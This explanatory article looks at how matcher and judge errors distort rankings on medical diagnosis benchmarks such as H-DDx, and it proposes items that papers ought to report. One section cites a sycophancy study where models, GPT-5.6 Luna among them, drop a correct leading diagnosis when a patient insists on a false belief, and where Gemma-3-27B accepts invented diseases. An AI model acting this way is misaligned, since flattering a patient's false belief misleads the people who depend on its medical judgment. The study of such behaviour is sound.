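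The experts blamed the mapping program for 22% to 23% of the 190 randomly sampled mapping failures. About half were invalid or invented disease names, which no program should map. Adding the experts' codes repaired 41 to 53 names and changed the first diagnosis in five to nine cases, but no first diagnosis went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A mapping failure changes top-1 accuracy only if the lost name was the right disease or was ranked above it. The experts reviewed only failed mappings, so their review doesn't measure how often the program accepted a wrong one.

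Hierarchical scores reduce the penalty for some matching errors, as Lim and colleagues argue. If each of the seven miscoded names in their test had been the right diagnosis, the wrong codes would still have earned an average hierarchical F1 of 0.53. The loss over all 101 names would then be about 3 points instead of 7. But a wrong code can also bring a wrong diagnosis closer to the reference, which their test doesn't measure.

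### Errors that differ between models

A matcher with the same error rates for every model narrows the gaps between their scores but keeps their order. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when the matcher handles one model's wording better than another's. Suppose model A is right in 40% of cases and model B in 42%, but the matcher accepts 93% of A's right answers and only 85% of B's. If it also accepts 2% of each model's wrong answers, A scores 38.4% and B 36.9%, so the better model comes second. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens A's false lead from 1.5 to 1.7 points, because the correction divides by 0.91 (0.93 − 0.02).

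In the sycophancy study by Manoranjan and colleagues, comparing unlinked names as plain text would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of changed diagnoses by 22.2 points on DiagnosisArena and 4.5 points on MedQA. It would have moved every other model's rate by at most 2.6 points on either dataset.

When patients insisted on a false belief in the DiagnosisArena cases, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in about 33% of conversations, the fourth-lowest rate of the nine models. An extra 22 points from matcher errors would probably have put it sixth, behind MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and readers would have attributed the difference to the model.

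Comparing plain text would also have missed some real changes. Gemma-3-27B sometimes accepted a patient's invented disease but added a short description to its name. Missing these cases would have lowered Gemma's measured rate of accepting invented diseases on MedQA by 17.8 points.

Matching errors can still favor some models over others in H-DDx, even though all models share one table of codes, because a wrong code for "transient fatigue" affects only the models that write that term. To measure this bias, Lim and colleagues would need to calculate matching accuracy separately for each model.

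Le Bronnec and Yokota instead had each model assign disease codes to its own answers. Over five attempts, the best set-up of Qwen3.6-27B found a share of the reference diagnoses 2.2 percentage points higher than one set-up of DeepSeek-V4-Flash did (95% interval 0.9 to 3.5). The interval only covers uncertainty from the choice of cases, so the lead could still be due to a difference in how well the models assign codes.

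### When a correction makes the ranking worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can fail. The study compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with known answers. For Mistral Large, one of the judges, s − f (where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

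| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the scores with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler's version of prediction-powered inference, which gives less weight to a poor judge, put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

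Disease matching should rarely go this wrong, because deciding whether two names mean the same disease is easier than marking a biology answer. The matcher in the earlier example has an s − f of 0.91. But Fiedler also found a false lead in mathematics, where the judge's error rates for the two models weren't clearly different. Qwen led by 4.6 points in the uncorrected scores, while the true gap between the models was 0.3 points. Small differences in error rates matter most when models are nearly tied, as many are in H-DDx.

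### What a benchmark paper should report

According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce judge error. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people, because a small bias towards one model can look like a real difference between models.

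In a more specific checklist, Fiedler asks researchers to state whether they corrected their scores, whether the models shared one set of error rates, and what each confidence interval covers. They should also give the judge's error rates for each model and make weaker claims when those rates are poor or unequal.

This advice covers judges that answer yes or no. Scores based on disease codes need further details. Each item below would have exposed or prevented a problem in a published study.

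| What to report | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, national version and year, kept fixed | A study counted M54.50 as an invented code, although it had become the valid US code for low back pain |
| Full table of names and codes | Lim and colleagues print the code for systemic sclerosis next to lupus |
| Share of unmapped answers for each model, and how they were scored | One model in the rare-disease fusion study had no usable list for 955 of 2,227 cases |
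| Flat and hierarchical scores against the same reference | MediPhi rose from 20th to 2nd when the reference, matcher and metric all changed |
| Scores at each level of the tree, with a baseline | One fixed list for every patient scores about 0.57 at chapter level in H-DDx, where real models score about 0.60 |
| Confidence intervals | Ten models in H-DDx have HDF1 scores within 0.01 of one another |
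| A clinician-checked sample for every model | Plain-text matching would have added 22.2 points to one model's rate of changed diagnoses |

How unmapped answers are counted can change a score considerably. OpenBioLLM-8B ranked the right disease first in 2.0% of cases when its 955 unusable lists were counted as wrong. Excluding those lists would raise its accuracy to about 3.5%, even though its diagnoses would be the same. Counting an unusable list as wrong is reasonable if the model wrote nonsense but unfair if the mapping program failed, so a paper should report the number of each.

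The clinician-checked sample takes the most work, but it is manageable. For H-DDx, 200 answers from each of the 22 models would make 4,400 comparisons, or about 12 hours of work at ten seconds each. The sample should be random, so that common names appear as often as the model uses them, and the clinicians shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. With the error rates from the first example, 200 comparisons would measure a model's matching bias to within about 2.8 points. That is precise enough to catch an error like the one for GPT-5.6 Luna, but not to determine whether a two-point gap between models is real.
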